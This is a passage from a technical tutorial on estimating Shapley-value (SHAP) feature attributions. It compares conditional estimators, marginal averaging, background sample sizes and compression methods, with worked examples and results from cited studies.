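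Sundararajan and Najmi also use the table to argue that conditional SHAP violates linearity. They treat $y^2$ as a model of $y$ alone and the second model as a model of $x$ alone, so $y$ gets 22.5 from the first and 0 from the second. For the sum of the two models, the prediction is 30 and the mean is 3.5, and each feature gets 13.25. The totals for $y$ differ because the set of players changes. If both features are players in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

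The example still matters for an ensemble of decision trees, which averages the predictions of trees that may each use only some features. Explaining each tree with only its own features and averaging the results will not give the ensemble's scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found large discrepancies even with two trees of depth two.

Demand monotonicity can also fail. Suppose the model is $100x+y$ and the data consist of three equally common points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional score of $y$ falls from 16.1 at (1, 0) to −7.9 at (1, 1), although the model's output rises with $y$. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$ in these data, so learning that $y$ is 0 raises the expected prediction.

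Sundararajan and Najmi checked the problem on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten features and a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. Their linear model used only three features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. For 20 patients, the conditional scores from the table were nonzero for the seven unused features too, while the baseline Shapley scores for those features were zero. The conditional scores still differed between features because some features, such as sex, have values that occur in many rows. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten conditional scores identical.

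### Accepting near matches

An obvious fix is to count rows close to the explained point as matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on the diabetes data, first accepting rows within 0.1 standard deviations of the point in every known feature, then within 0.2. The scores changed with the width, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose it.

A calculation shows why the choice is hard. Take 1,000 rows of independent, uniform features and an explained point away from the edges. These are the expected numbers of matching rows:

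| Known features | Within 0.1 standard deviations | Within 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 115 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

A window width that matches enough rows on one known feature matches almost none on three or four, and a model with ten features has many coalitions larger than that. More rows match when the features are dependent, but the number still falls quickly as the coalition grows.

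*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes a refinement that Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland published in 2021. For each coalition, the method measures how far every row is from the explained point in the known features, allowing for their scales and correlations. A bell-shaped function turns these distances into weights, and the method keeps the rows with the largest weights until they hold, for instance, 95% of the total. It then fills in the explained point's absent features with the values from each of these rows and takes the weighted average of the model's predictions. The method assumes that cases with similar known values have similarly distributed absent values.

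Keeping the known values fixed makes a large difference when the neighbourhood is wide. If the neighbourhood covers the whole table, averaging the rows' own predictions, as Sundararajan and Najmi did, gives $x_1$ alone the value 0.25, the same as when no features are known. If the full coalition keeps its value of 0.72, the last feature added gets the whole difference, and both scores are 0.235 again. The refined method instead averages $0.9\cdot x_2$ over all rows and gets about 0.45. This makes it the same as marginal SHAP, which is correct here because the features are independent.

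A narrow neighbourhood instead makes the estimate noisy. If we leave out the explained point and use only the nearest row, that row's $x_2$ is essentially random, and the estimate of 0.45 has a standard deviation of 0.26. With 100 nearby rows, the standard deviation falls to 0.026.

### Modelling the absent features

Other methods use all the rows to build a model of how the features depend on one another, and then draw absent values from it. The simplest assumes that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. One estimates their means and covariances, and a standard formula gives the distribution of the absent features for any known values. With two features of means $\mu_1,\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the absent second feature has mean

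$$\mu_2+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}(x_1-\mu_1)$$

and variance $\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)$. The method needs no matching rows, but if the true relation is curved, or if incomes have a long upper tail, it draws from the wrong distribution however large the table is.

A Gaussian copula relaxes this assumption by requiring only the dependence between features to be Gaussian, so each feature keeps its own distribution. The method replaces each value with its rank, converts the rank to the matching quantile of a normal distribution, applies the Gaussian formula, and converts the results back to the original scale.

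Suppose the two uniform features of the running example have a correlation of 0.5 on the normal scale. The value $x_1=0.9$ lies at the 90th percentile, which is 1.28 on that scale. The absent feature then has mean 0.64 and variance 0.75, and it averages 0.69 instead of 0.5 after conversion back to the original scale. The average prediction given $x_1$ alone is therefore 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.62, and given $x_2$ alone it is 0.50. The overall average prediction rises to 0.29 because high values now tend to occur together. The conditional scores are 0.27 and 0.16, and the marginal scores for the same data are 0.24 and 0.19.

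Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, avoid assuming a distribution and also allow categorical features. For each coalition they grow a conditional inference tree, with the known features as inputs and the absent ones as the outcome. At each node the algorithm tests whether the absent features are independent of the known ones. Only if the test rejects independence does the algorithm split the data, using the known feature with the strongest evidence of dependence. To explain a prediction, they find the leaf that contains the explained point and draw absent values from the training rows there.

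This method assumes that all rows in a leaf have the same distribution of absent values. The significance level of the test controls the smoothing, since a higher level produces deeper trees and smaller leaves. For independent features the tree should rarely split, so the method comes close to marginal SHAP without assuming independence. Its main drawback is that it needs a separate tree for almost every coalition, or $2^d-2$ trees for $d$ features.

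A generative neural network can handle all coalitions with one model. The network that Olsen and colleagues use, called VAEAC, learns to fill in features that are hidden at random during training. It assumes no particular distribution, but it has to learn a very large number of conditional distributions from the same rows. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained an earlier network of this kind, which Christopher Frye and colleagues had proposed in 2020, on small photographs. The completed images often disagreed with the visible parts, for example in the colour of a truck. Pasting the visible part back restores the known values, but the filled-in part still doesn't match them.

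### Regressing the prediction on the known features

We can also estimate the conditional average without sampling values for the absent features. The conditional average of a quantity is the function of the known features that predicts it with the smallest mean squared error. So we compute the model's prediction for each row of the table and regress these predictions on the known features alone. In the running example, a regression of $x_1\cdot x_2$ on $x_1$ should give roughly $0.5\cdot x_1$, which is 0.45 when $x_1 = 0.9$.

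Separate regression fits a new model for every coalition, while surrogate regression fits one model for all of them, with extra inputs that mark which features are absent. Olsen and colleagues build the surrogate model's training data by combining every row with every coalition, so 1,000 rows become 254,000 with eight features and about 65.5 million with sixteen.

Regression requires a fitted function flexible enough to follow the true conditional average, but too much flexibility brings back the equal scores. Yeh and colleagues prove that the function with the smallest squared error on the table is exactly the row-matching average. If every value is unique, a sufficiently flexible regression therefore memorises the prediction for each value.

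Their example has three independent standard normal features and the model $10x_1-10x_2$, which ignores the third feature. The explained point is (3, −3, 10), with a prediction of 60, so the correct scores are 30, 30 and 0. The explained point is the only one in the table near $x_3=10$, so the estimated value of $x_3$ alone is close to 60 instead of 0. The values 3 and −3 are less extreme, and the estimated values of $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone are close to the correct 30. If every larger coalition has a value of 60, the scores are 15, 15 and 30, and the irrelevant feature scores twice as high as either of the others.

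Yeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with increasingly large tables. With 100,000 rows, a nearest-neighbour regression still gave the third feature a higher score than the average of the other two, and its scores were approaching equality. An estimator that averaged over a smoothed model of the data also failed with about 1,000 rows, but it scored the third feature near zero with more than 10,000.

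The theorem covers regressions without effective limits on their flexibility, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularisation can prevent the collapse. The test point is extreme, at ten standard deviations from the mean, but people often ask for explanations of unusual cases. Zhao and colleagues found the same error in a less artificial set-up. They added a noise feature to two real data sets, with its values drawn from around 0 in 99.9% of rows and from around 10 in the rest. A neural surrogate trained on the full training sets still gave the noise high importance in the rare rows.

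### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional scores. They drew 1,000 training rows and 250 test rows with eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and features further apart had weaker correlations. The outcomes ranged from a weighted sum of the features to curved effects with interactions.

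With independent features, conditional inference trees and marginal averaging were among the most accurate methods. With dependent features, the Gaussian and copula methods did best in most settings, partly because the data were Gaussian. Marginal averaging was often the worst when the correlation was 0.9. When Olsen and colleagues switched to a skewed distribution with heavy tails, a method built on that distribution was the most accurate and VAEAC was generally second. Marginal averaging did relatively better with only 100 training rows, because that was too little data to learn the dependence.

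For real data nobody knows the true scores. Olsen and colleagues therefore used a criterion from Frye's group, the mean squared difference between the full prediction and the estimated value of each coalition, averaged over test cases and coalitions. The true conditional average minimises this quantity, so lower is better, but the minimum itself is unknown. The criterion can rank methods without showing how close the best one is to the truth. These are some of the results:

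| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 8.672 | 0.203 | 0.145 |
| Weighted neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |

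In the abalone data, which describe the size and weight of shellfish, the features have an average correlation of 0.89, and marginal averaging estimates the conditional value very poorly. In the wine data, the average correlation is 0.20, and the differences between methods are smaller. Random forests give the best estimates on the wine data, where the model being explained is also a random forest, and linear regressions do well on the diabetes data, where the model is linear. Olsen and colleagues recommend that anyone using regression choose one of the same form as the model.

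The criterion requires held-out test cases, because a collapsed estimator gets a perfect score of zero on its own training rows. It has memorised those rows and assigns the full prediction to every non-empty coalition of each one.

The more accurate methods can be slow. For census data with 14 features, the best method fitted boosted trees to each of more than 16,000 coalitions and used 35 days of processor time. In the simulations, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions of one slow model. A flexible regression took under two minutes to train for all coalitions, then explained the same 250 predictions in half a second.

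Later work has made these estimators easier to use without settling which is best. Jullum and colleagues describe the 2025 version of the shapr software, which includes all the methods in the table and computes the criterion automatically. They recommend trying several methods on each data set. shapr also allows a different method for each coalition size. A Gaussian model may be good enough when only a few features are absent, while a more flexible method handles the harder coalitions with few known features. In an example with daily bicycle rentals, conditional inference trees did better than marginal averaging. Their mean squared difference was 1,169,051, which gives a root mean squared difference of about 1,080 rentals, compared with an average of roughly 4,500 rentals a day. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the absent features affect the prediction.

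Aanes (2026), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, fits the linear regressions for all coalitions together instead of one after another. This is as accurate as shapr's separate linear regressions and cuts the time from hours to minutes or seconds. In one case it fitted more than two million regressions within minutes. The method still makes the linear assumption, though. In Olsen and colleagues' results, separate linear regressions did no better than marginal averaging on the wine data (0.146 against 0.145) or the census data (0.043 against 0.041).

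### Too little smoothing and too much

Zhao and colleagues treat all these failures in one framework. Let $\hat v_N$ be the value function estimated from $N$ rows, $\hat v_\infty$ its limit as the table grows without end, and $v$ the true conditional value function. The error in a feature's score then splits into two parts:

$$\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(v)=\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}}+\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

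Observation bias comes from having too few rows for the method, and a narrow neighbourhood or a deep tree tends to increase it. Despite its name, it includes random error that can go in either direction. Structural bias comes from assumptions that remain wrong with any number of rows, and tends to increase with a wide neighbourhood or a false independence assumption.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate too little smoothing with the model $10x_2$, 100 rows of independent features, and the explained point (5, 1), where 5 is an outlier. Row matching gives both features a score of about 5, although the first should get 0 and the second 10. They call such an explanation over-informative because it credits a feature with information it doesn't carry.

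They illustrate the opposite error with two features that measure the same thing in different units, so that $x_1=2x_2$ in every row. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ make identical predictions on all real data, since both equal $21x_2$. At the point (2, 1), when both features average zero, marginal SHAP gives scores of 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 10.5 for both models. Zhao and colleagues call the marginal scores under-informative because they don't reflect the dependence between the features.

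They also write that exact row matching has no structural bias because it converges to the true conditional average. This is true for features with finitely many values, where the number of matches grows with the table. For a truly continuous feature, no second row ever matches, so the scores stay equal however large the table gets, and the error is structural by their own definition. Convergence requires averaging over a neighbourhood that shrinks as the table grows, but slowly enough that the number of rows inside it keeps increasing.

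Zhao and colleagues used hourly bicycle rental data and census data to measure how quickly the scores settled as the number of rows increased from 10 to 10,000. Marginal scores had stabilised by 1,000 rows. Scores from a neural surrogate were much more sensitive to the number of rows, and on the census data their observation bias was still well above that of the other methods at 10,000 rows.

### The dispute over marginal averaging

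Marginal SHAP avoids the collapse because it doesn't require rows that match the known value. It combines $x_1=0.9$ with the $x_2$ of any row, so a table of a few hundred rows gives a usable average. However, some of these combinations could not occur. Zhao and colleagues mention a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic.

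To estimate how common such combinations are, they trained a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones and counted a combination as implausible if the classifier gave it less than a 30% chance of being real. With marginal averaging, 53.8% of combinations were implausible on the bicycle data and 44.8% on the census data. Drawing each absent feature from a different row raised these shares to 75.7% and 69.0%, because it also breaks the dependence among the absent features. The shares depend on the classifier and the threshold, and a combination counted as implausible may still be possible, but they show that marginal scores can be computed largely from inputs unlike the training data.

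Defenders of marginal SHAP want explanations that are "true to the model". Dominik Janzing and colleagues gave this position a causal argument in 2020. A program's output depends only on the numbers someone enters. Setting one input to 0.9 leaves the other inputs as they were, even if the corresponding quantities in the world tend to move together. The effect of setting the known inputs is therefore an average over the ordinary distribution of the absent ones, which is the marginal value function. In the notation of causal inference,

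$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical example. Suppose fairness rules forbid a model from using a certain feature, and the model doesn't use it. The feature's conditional score may still be large, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model breaks the rule. Marginal SHAP gives the feature a score of zero.

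Other researchers want explanations that are "true to the data". Aas and colleagues showed that assuming independence can make estimates of conditional scores very inaccurate, and Frye and colleagues objected that marginal averaging relies on predictions in regions where nobody trained the model to behave sensibly. The first point is a weak objection to marginal scores, since they aren't meant to estimate conditional scores. The second is stronger. The two models that both equal $21x_2$ on real data differ only on inputs that never occur, yet the marginal scores are 20 and 1 for one model and 2 and 19 for the other. A defender of marginal scores can reply that the models are different programs, and that the difference would matter if one of the two measuring instruments broke.

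The fairness example can also support the conditional side. A lender's model might ignore ethnicity but use postcodes that largely reveal it. Marginal SHAP gives ethnicity a score of zero, while conditional SHAP can give it a non-zero score that reflects the indirect connection. Yeh and colleagues note that researchers have seen such scores both as a strength and as a flaw. An auditor needs the marginal score to check whether the model uses the forbidden ethnicity column, but the conditional score is more useful for checking whether its decisions track ethnicity.

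Marginal SHAP is also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can hide a model's bias by changing its outputs only on unrealistic inputs. The model still makes biased decisions about real people, but its explanations look harmless. Yeh and colleagues tested whether conditional scores resist this attack. They trained a neural network on census data with an artificial dependence on sex, then changed its outputs on inputs away from the data, keeping its decisions the same for over 99% of test cases. The marginal and baseline scores for sex turned negative. The conditional scores held up better but still fell by more than half, so conditional SHAP, as people estimate it in practice, is not a reliable defence either.

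Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, which gives unrealistic combinations almost no weight:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

In their test, the resulting scores for sex barely changed under the attack. However, the scores now add up to a difference in the product of prediction and density, rather than a difference in prediction alone, so a feature can get a high score merely because its value is common. They therefore don't explain why a loan application failed.

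When the problem is a few features that measure nearly the same thing, treating them as one player is simpler, and shapr supports this. In the bicycle data, temperature and perceived temperature have a correlation of 0.99, yet marginal SHAP gave far more credit to temperature. As one player, they always enter and leave together, so marginal averaging no longer combines the temperature of a hot day with the perceived temperature of a cold one. The two models that equal $21x_2$ also get the same explanation, a score of 21 for the pair.

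## Replacing the average over the data with a background sample

Marginal SHAP needs no matching rows, but it does need the average prediction over all the values that the absent features can take. For continuous features, this average is an integral:

$$v(S)=\int f(x_S,z_{\bar S})\,p(z_{\bar S})\,dz_{\bar S},$$

where $p$ is the joint density of the absent features. In the running example, the integral amounts to multiplying by 0.5. For a neural network with twenty inputs, nobody knows $p$, and the integral would rarely have a closed formula even if they did. Software therefore takes $K$ rows $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(K)}$ from the data as a background sample and averages over those:

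$$\hat v_K(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big).$$

According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP with its default settings is the most widely deployed implementation of this approach.

### One explanation per background row

Each term of the sum is the value function of baseline Shapley with one background row as the reference input. The estimated game is therefore the average of $K$ baseline games. Shapley values are linear, so the scores average in the same way:

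$$\phi_i(\hat v_K)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i^{(k)},$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the baseline Shapley score of feature $i$ with row $k$ as the reference. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, describe SHAP with several reference inputs in the same way. The identity requires every coalition to use the same $K$ rows.

This turns background error into an elementary sampling problem. If we draw the rows independently at random, the $K$ baseline scores are independent draws from a distribution whose mean is the exact marginal score. The estimate is right on average for any $K$, and its standard error is

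$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s baseline scores over all possible background rows. Halving the error takes four times as many rows, and four times as many model evaluations.

This formula does not depend on the number of features or on whether they are continuous. A few hundred rows can be enough for a model with fifty continuous inputs if the baseline scores do not vary much. A feature that the model ignores gets exactly zero from every row, so, unlike row matching, a small background sample cannot give it a spurious score.

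The formula gives the standard error relative to the scores for the whole population. Someone who only wants the scores for a fixed table of $N$ rows, and draws the $K$ background rows from it without replacement, can multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{(N-K)/(N-1)}$. With 100 rows out of 1,000, this reduces the error by 5%. Using all 1,000 rows removes the error for that table's scores, but they can still differ from the population's because the table is itself a sample.

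### Two background rows that reverse the ranking

In the running example, the baseline scores for a background row $(b_1,b_2)$ are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.9-b_1)(0.8+b_2),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-b_2)(0.9+b_1).$$

A row with a low $b_1$ gives $x_1$ a high score, because 0.9 is then a large change from the reference. These are the scores for two background samples of two rows each:

| Background | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
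|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4900 | 0.1100 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0.4250 | −0.0650 |
| Average of these two rows | 0.4575 | 0.0225 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.1500 | 0.4500 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.0000 | 0.3600 |
| Average of these two rows | 0.0750 | 0.4050 |
| Exact marginal scores | 0.2600 | 0.2100 |

$x_1$ appears to account for nearly the whole prediction with the first sample, and $x_2$ does with the second, even though the model, the explained point and the four coalitions are the same in both calculations.

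Checking that the scores add up would not reveal the problem. The model's average prediction is 0.24 over each pair of rows, so both sets of scores add up to 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48, as they should. Efficiency holds exactly for any background sample because it holds for each row in the sample.

Two rows are of course very few. To see what happens with more, take the gap between the two scores. For one background row it is

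$$\phi_1-\phi_2=0.9\,b_2-0.8\,b_1,$$

which has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.348, seven times the mean. With a single random row as background, the ranking comes out reversed with a probability of exactly 4/9, or 44%. For larger samples, a normal approximation gives the following results:

| Background rows | Standard error of $x_1$'s score | Standard error of $x_2$'s score | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a reversed ranking |
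|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.110 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 | about 3 in a million |

The gap between the two scores has a larger error than it would if their errors were independent, because a row that raises one score tends to lower the other (the correlation is −0.43). Calculating the difference for each row and taking the standard deviation of those differences accounts for this correlation, so it is a better way to check whether a ranking is reliable.

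The number of background rows needed depends on the point being explained as well as the model, so a sample size that works for one applicant can be too small for another. At (0.9, 0.3), where the exact scores are 0.16 and −0.14, samples of ten random rows reverse the ranking less than once in a thousand. At (0.9, 0.8), it takes about 130 rows to bring the chance of a reversal below 5% and about 260 to bring it below 1%.

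In practice $\sigma_i$ is unknown, but one can estimate it from the background sample. Most software returns only the averaged scores, so a simple approach is to divide 100 background rows into ten groups of ten, explain the prediction once with each group, and average the ten results. The standard deviation of the ten scores, divided by $\sqrt{10}$, estimates the standard error of that average. This takes hardly any more model evaluations than a single run with all 100 rows. If the software also samples coalitions, the standard deviation includes the error from that sampling too.

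The estimate is unreliable when there are very few rows. In the first sample above, the two scores for $x_1$ are 0.49 and 0.425, which give an estimated standard error of about 0.03, but the actual error is 0.20.

### What the software does by default

The SHAP library's developers recommend using the whole training set as the background for KernelSHAP when the problem is small, and a single reference value or a k-means summary of the data when it is larger. Using a single reference value replaces marginal SHAP with baseline Shapley, so the scores explain how the prediction differs from the model's output at that reference value instead of from its average output over the data.

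The Independent masker, the library's standard component for filling in absent values in tables, uses at most 100 rows by default. If a user supplies more, the SHAP code draws a subsample of 100. In the running example, a user who supplied 10,000 rows without raising the limit would have a 7.5% chance of getting a reversed ranking. Using all 10,000 rows would make that chance negligible. The documentation describes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows as reasonable choices, but the standard error with 1 row is more than thirty times the standard error with 1,000.

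For the tree explainer's interventional mode, which computes marginal scores, the SHAP developers recommend 100 to 1,000 random rows and note that running time is proportional to the number of rows. Defaults differ between packages. *Kernel SHAP*, the manual page for the R package kernelshap, gives a default of 200 rows and a typical range of 50 to 500. For up to eight features, the package returns SHAP values described there as exact for the selected background data. In the example, 0.4575 and 0.0225 would be exact in this sense.

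None of these numbers is based on the model being explained, and no fixed number could suit every model. In the running example, a standard error of 0.01 for $x_1$ requires about 400 rows. If the standard deviation of the baseline scores were twice as large, it would require about 1,600.

### What an early study of background size found

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) used hospital data to test the common recommendation of 100 background rows. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They drew 100 random background samples at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows. With each sample, they used DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks, to explain the predictions for 13,476 admissions held out of training.

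For each feature they computed the variance of the absolute scores over the 100 samples and added it up over all admissions. These are some of the results:

| Feature | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 153.3 | 22.2 | 11.2 |
| Heart rate | 26.7 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 271.3 | 44.3 | 24.1 |
| Platelet count | 325.3 | 49.5 | 23.2 |
| Sodium | 60.2 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

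According to the standard-error formula, using ten times as many rows should divide the variance by ten. Across the study's 21 features, the variance fell by a median factor of about 13, with a range from 5 to 23. This is reasonably close, given that each variance was estimated from only 100 samples and is for absolute rather than signed scores.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the features by their total absolute scores over all admissions. Two rankings from different background samples mostly agreed on which quarter of the list a feature belonged to, even with 100 rows. The exact order was much less stable. The average of a measure of how many neighbouring pairs two rankings shared, where 1 means full agreement, rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000. Features at the top and bottom of the list kept their places better than those in the middle, as one would expect if the middle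 features had similar scores.

Yuan and colleagues advise using as many rows as computing resources allow, and timing a pilot run with 100 rows to work out how many that is. They tested one data set and one network, and did not derive an optimal size. Researchers have since tested more models and larger backgrounds, and looked for better ways to choose the rows.

### Replacing rows with cluster centres

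The k-means summary that the SHAP developers suggest is meant to represent the whole table with a few points. The algorithm starts with $K$ centres and assigns each row to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its rows, reassigns the rows, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. According to the documentation of Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans module*, a faster version of the SHAP library's function, each centre then gets a weight equal to the number of rows it represents, and each of its coordinates moves to the nearest value that occurs in the data for that feature.

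Suppose the four background rows from the example are the whole table. Their average scores are 0.26625 and 0.21375. Clustering the rows into two groups puts the first two together, with centre (0.3, 0.75), and the last two together, with centre (0.75, 0.3). Before rounding, the centres give scores of 0.27375 and 0.22125. Both are 0.0075 too high, a much smaller error than either pair of actual rows gives.

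The remaining error arises because averaging the inputs before applying the model discards how $b_1$ and $b_2$ vary together within the cluster. The two features increase together in the first two rows, so the model's predictions for those rows average 0.24, while its prediction at their centre is 0.225. Averaging the inputs first would make no difference for a linear model.

The difference can be large for a model with a threshold. Suppose the model predicts 1 if $x_1$ is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. One of the four rows is above the threshold, so the average prediction is 0.25 and the correct score of $x_1$ at the explained point is 0.75. Neither centre is above the threshold, so using the centres gives a score of 1. Rounding the centres to observed values does not help, because the centre coordinate 0.75 is halfway between 0.6 and 0.9. The score is 1 if the software rounds it to 0.6 and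 0.5 if it rounds it to 0.9.

Random rows could also miss the threshold, but their errors go in both directions and cancel over repeated samples. The centres' errors don't cancel this way, because the centres define a different background distribution and therefore a different game, with its own exact Shapley values. Those values get closer to the scores for the original rows only as the number of clusters increases, because every row eventually becomes its own centre.

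This difference is a bias if the explanation is supposed to compare an applicant with the applicants in the table. If someone publishes the centres and describes them as the comparison group, the target has changed and the scores are correct for that group. The same is true of any deliberately chosen background. A bank, for example, may have a good reason to compare a rejected applicant with approved applicants only. But people can also choose a background to manipulate the scores. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, mention earlier work on biased background sampling as a way to attack explanations. In the running example, a developer who wanted $x_1$ to look unimportant could publish the scores based on (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4).

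Clustering works best with few features and a smooth model. If 100 clusters divide the unit square into a ten-by-ten grid, the average of $x_1^2$ over the centres is 0.3325 instead of 0.3333, whereas the average over 100 random rows is typically off by 0.03. With ten independent features, just dividing each feature's range in two would take 1,024 clusters, so 100 centres miss much of the variation.

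In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared summaries of 100 cluster centres with samples of 100 random rows on a credit data set with ten features. The summaries changed little between runs, but their scores were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background scores as those from the random rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues also point out that KernelSHAP uses the cluster weights and the library's permutation method does not. With the permutation method, a cluster of five rows counts as much as one of 500.

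### Choosing representative rows by kernel thinning

Kernel thinning selects actual rows, but less haphazardly than random sampling. Baniecki and colleagues introduced it to SHAP as "compress then explain", in a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The method needs a kernel, a function $k(a,b)$ that is large when rows $a$ and $b$ are similar. The paper uses a Gaussian kernel, which falls along a bell-shaped curve as the distance between the rows grows.

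The kernel gives a measure of how badly a sample represents the table, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Writing $\bar k$ for the average similarity between the rows of two sets, we have

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k(\text{table},\text{table})+\bar k(\text{sample},\text{sample})-2\,\bar k(\text{table},\text{sample}).$$

A good sample resembles the table as a whole, but its rows are not too similar to one another. Random samples often contain near-duplicates in one region and leave gaps in another.

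Testing every possible sample would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly halves the data. Carrell, Gong and colleagues (2025) describe the basic step in *Low-Rank Thinning*. It keeps one of every two rows, choosing at random but favouring the row that leaves the smaller error. Seven rounds reduce 16,000 rows to 125. Comparing all the rows with one another would still be slow for a large table, so faster versions halve small blocks, join the results and halve again. Baniecki and colleagues use one of these, Compress++, which reduces $n$ rows to about $\sqrt n$.

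The MMD also equals the largest difference between a function's average over the table and its average over the sample, among all functions that are sufficiently smooth for the kernel. This matters for SHAP because each coalition value is the average over background rows $b$ of $f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$, viewed as a function of $b$. If the model is smooth, a small MMD therefore limits the error in every coalition value, and so in the scores.

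Baniecki and colleagues state a bound that does not require smoothness. The error of a coalition value is at most the model's largest absolute output times an estimate of the MMD. Their proof replaces an integral of the squared output with the square of its maximum, which is valid only if the inputs lie in a region of volume 1 or less, as they do when every feature is scaled to between 0 and 1. The bound also describes the worst case, so it is a reason to try the method but can't be used to predict how much the error will fall.

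The theory of thinning gives a better idea of the possible gain. With random selection, the MMD shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so an error of 1% takes 10,000 rows, as Carrell and colleagues note. With halving and certain simple kernels, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log K/K$, so about 650 rows would be enough if the constants were the same. With a Gaussian kernel, the guarantee also depends on the number of features, or on a smaller number if the rows lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension.

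Baniecki and colleagues tested the method on neural networks for five data sets with 7 to 23 features. They compared thinned and random background samples of the same size, about $\sqrt n$ rows out of 1,235 to 20,442, and repeated each selection 33 times. The reference was an explanation that used the full validation set, or up to 20 times as many rows as the sample if the set was large. Because the estimators are themselves random, they averaged the reference over three runs. These are the reductions in the mean absolute error of the SHAP scores on four of the data sets:

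| Data set | Features | KernelSHAP | Permutation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 40% | 45% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% | 32% |
| Synthetic Gaussian data | 20 | 38% | 27% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 23 | 39% | 33% |

On the fifth, a census data set, the permutation method's error fell by 21%. By the square-root rule, reducing the error by 39% with random sampling would take 2.7 times as many rows, which fits the overall finding that random sampling needs two to three times as many rows for the same accuracy. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 by thinning took less than a second, whereas KernelSHAP took half an hour to explain about 9,000 predictions with 128 background rows.

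They also tried k-medoids, a clustering method that represents each cluster by one of its own rows. It did not consistently match the data distribution better than random sampling, and it often led to larger errors in the explanations. This is indirect evidence about the SHAP library's k-means summary, because that summary uses cluster averages instead of actual rows.

At best, thinning reproduces the scores from the full table. Suppose the table in the running example has 1,000 random rows and the background sample has 100. With random selection, the score for $x_1$ has a standard error of 0.020 relative to the population. Perfect thinning would reduce this to 0.006, the standard error from using all 1,000 rows. The thinned sample also depends on random choices, and Hwang and colleagues found that the most important features can change between runs with this method too.

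Boosted decision trees are a difficult case because their predictions jump at thresholds, so they are not smooth for a Gaussian kernel. Baniecki and colleagues also ran the comparison with boosted trees on 30 more data sets, and thinning again improved the SHAP estimates.

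## Sampling coalitions instead of adding up all of them

Even with a fixed background sample, a model with many features has too many coalitions to compute a value for each. General-purpose software typically computes the values of a few thousand and estimates the scores from those. The resulting coalition-sampling error depends on which coalitions the software picks and how it combines their values.

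### Sampling random orders

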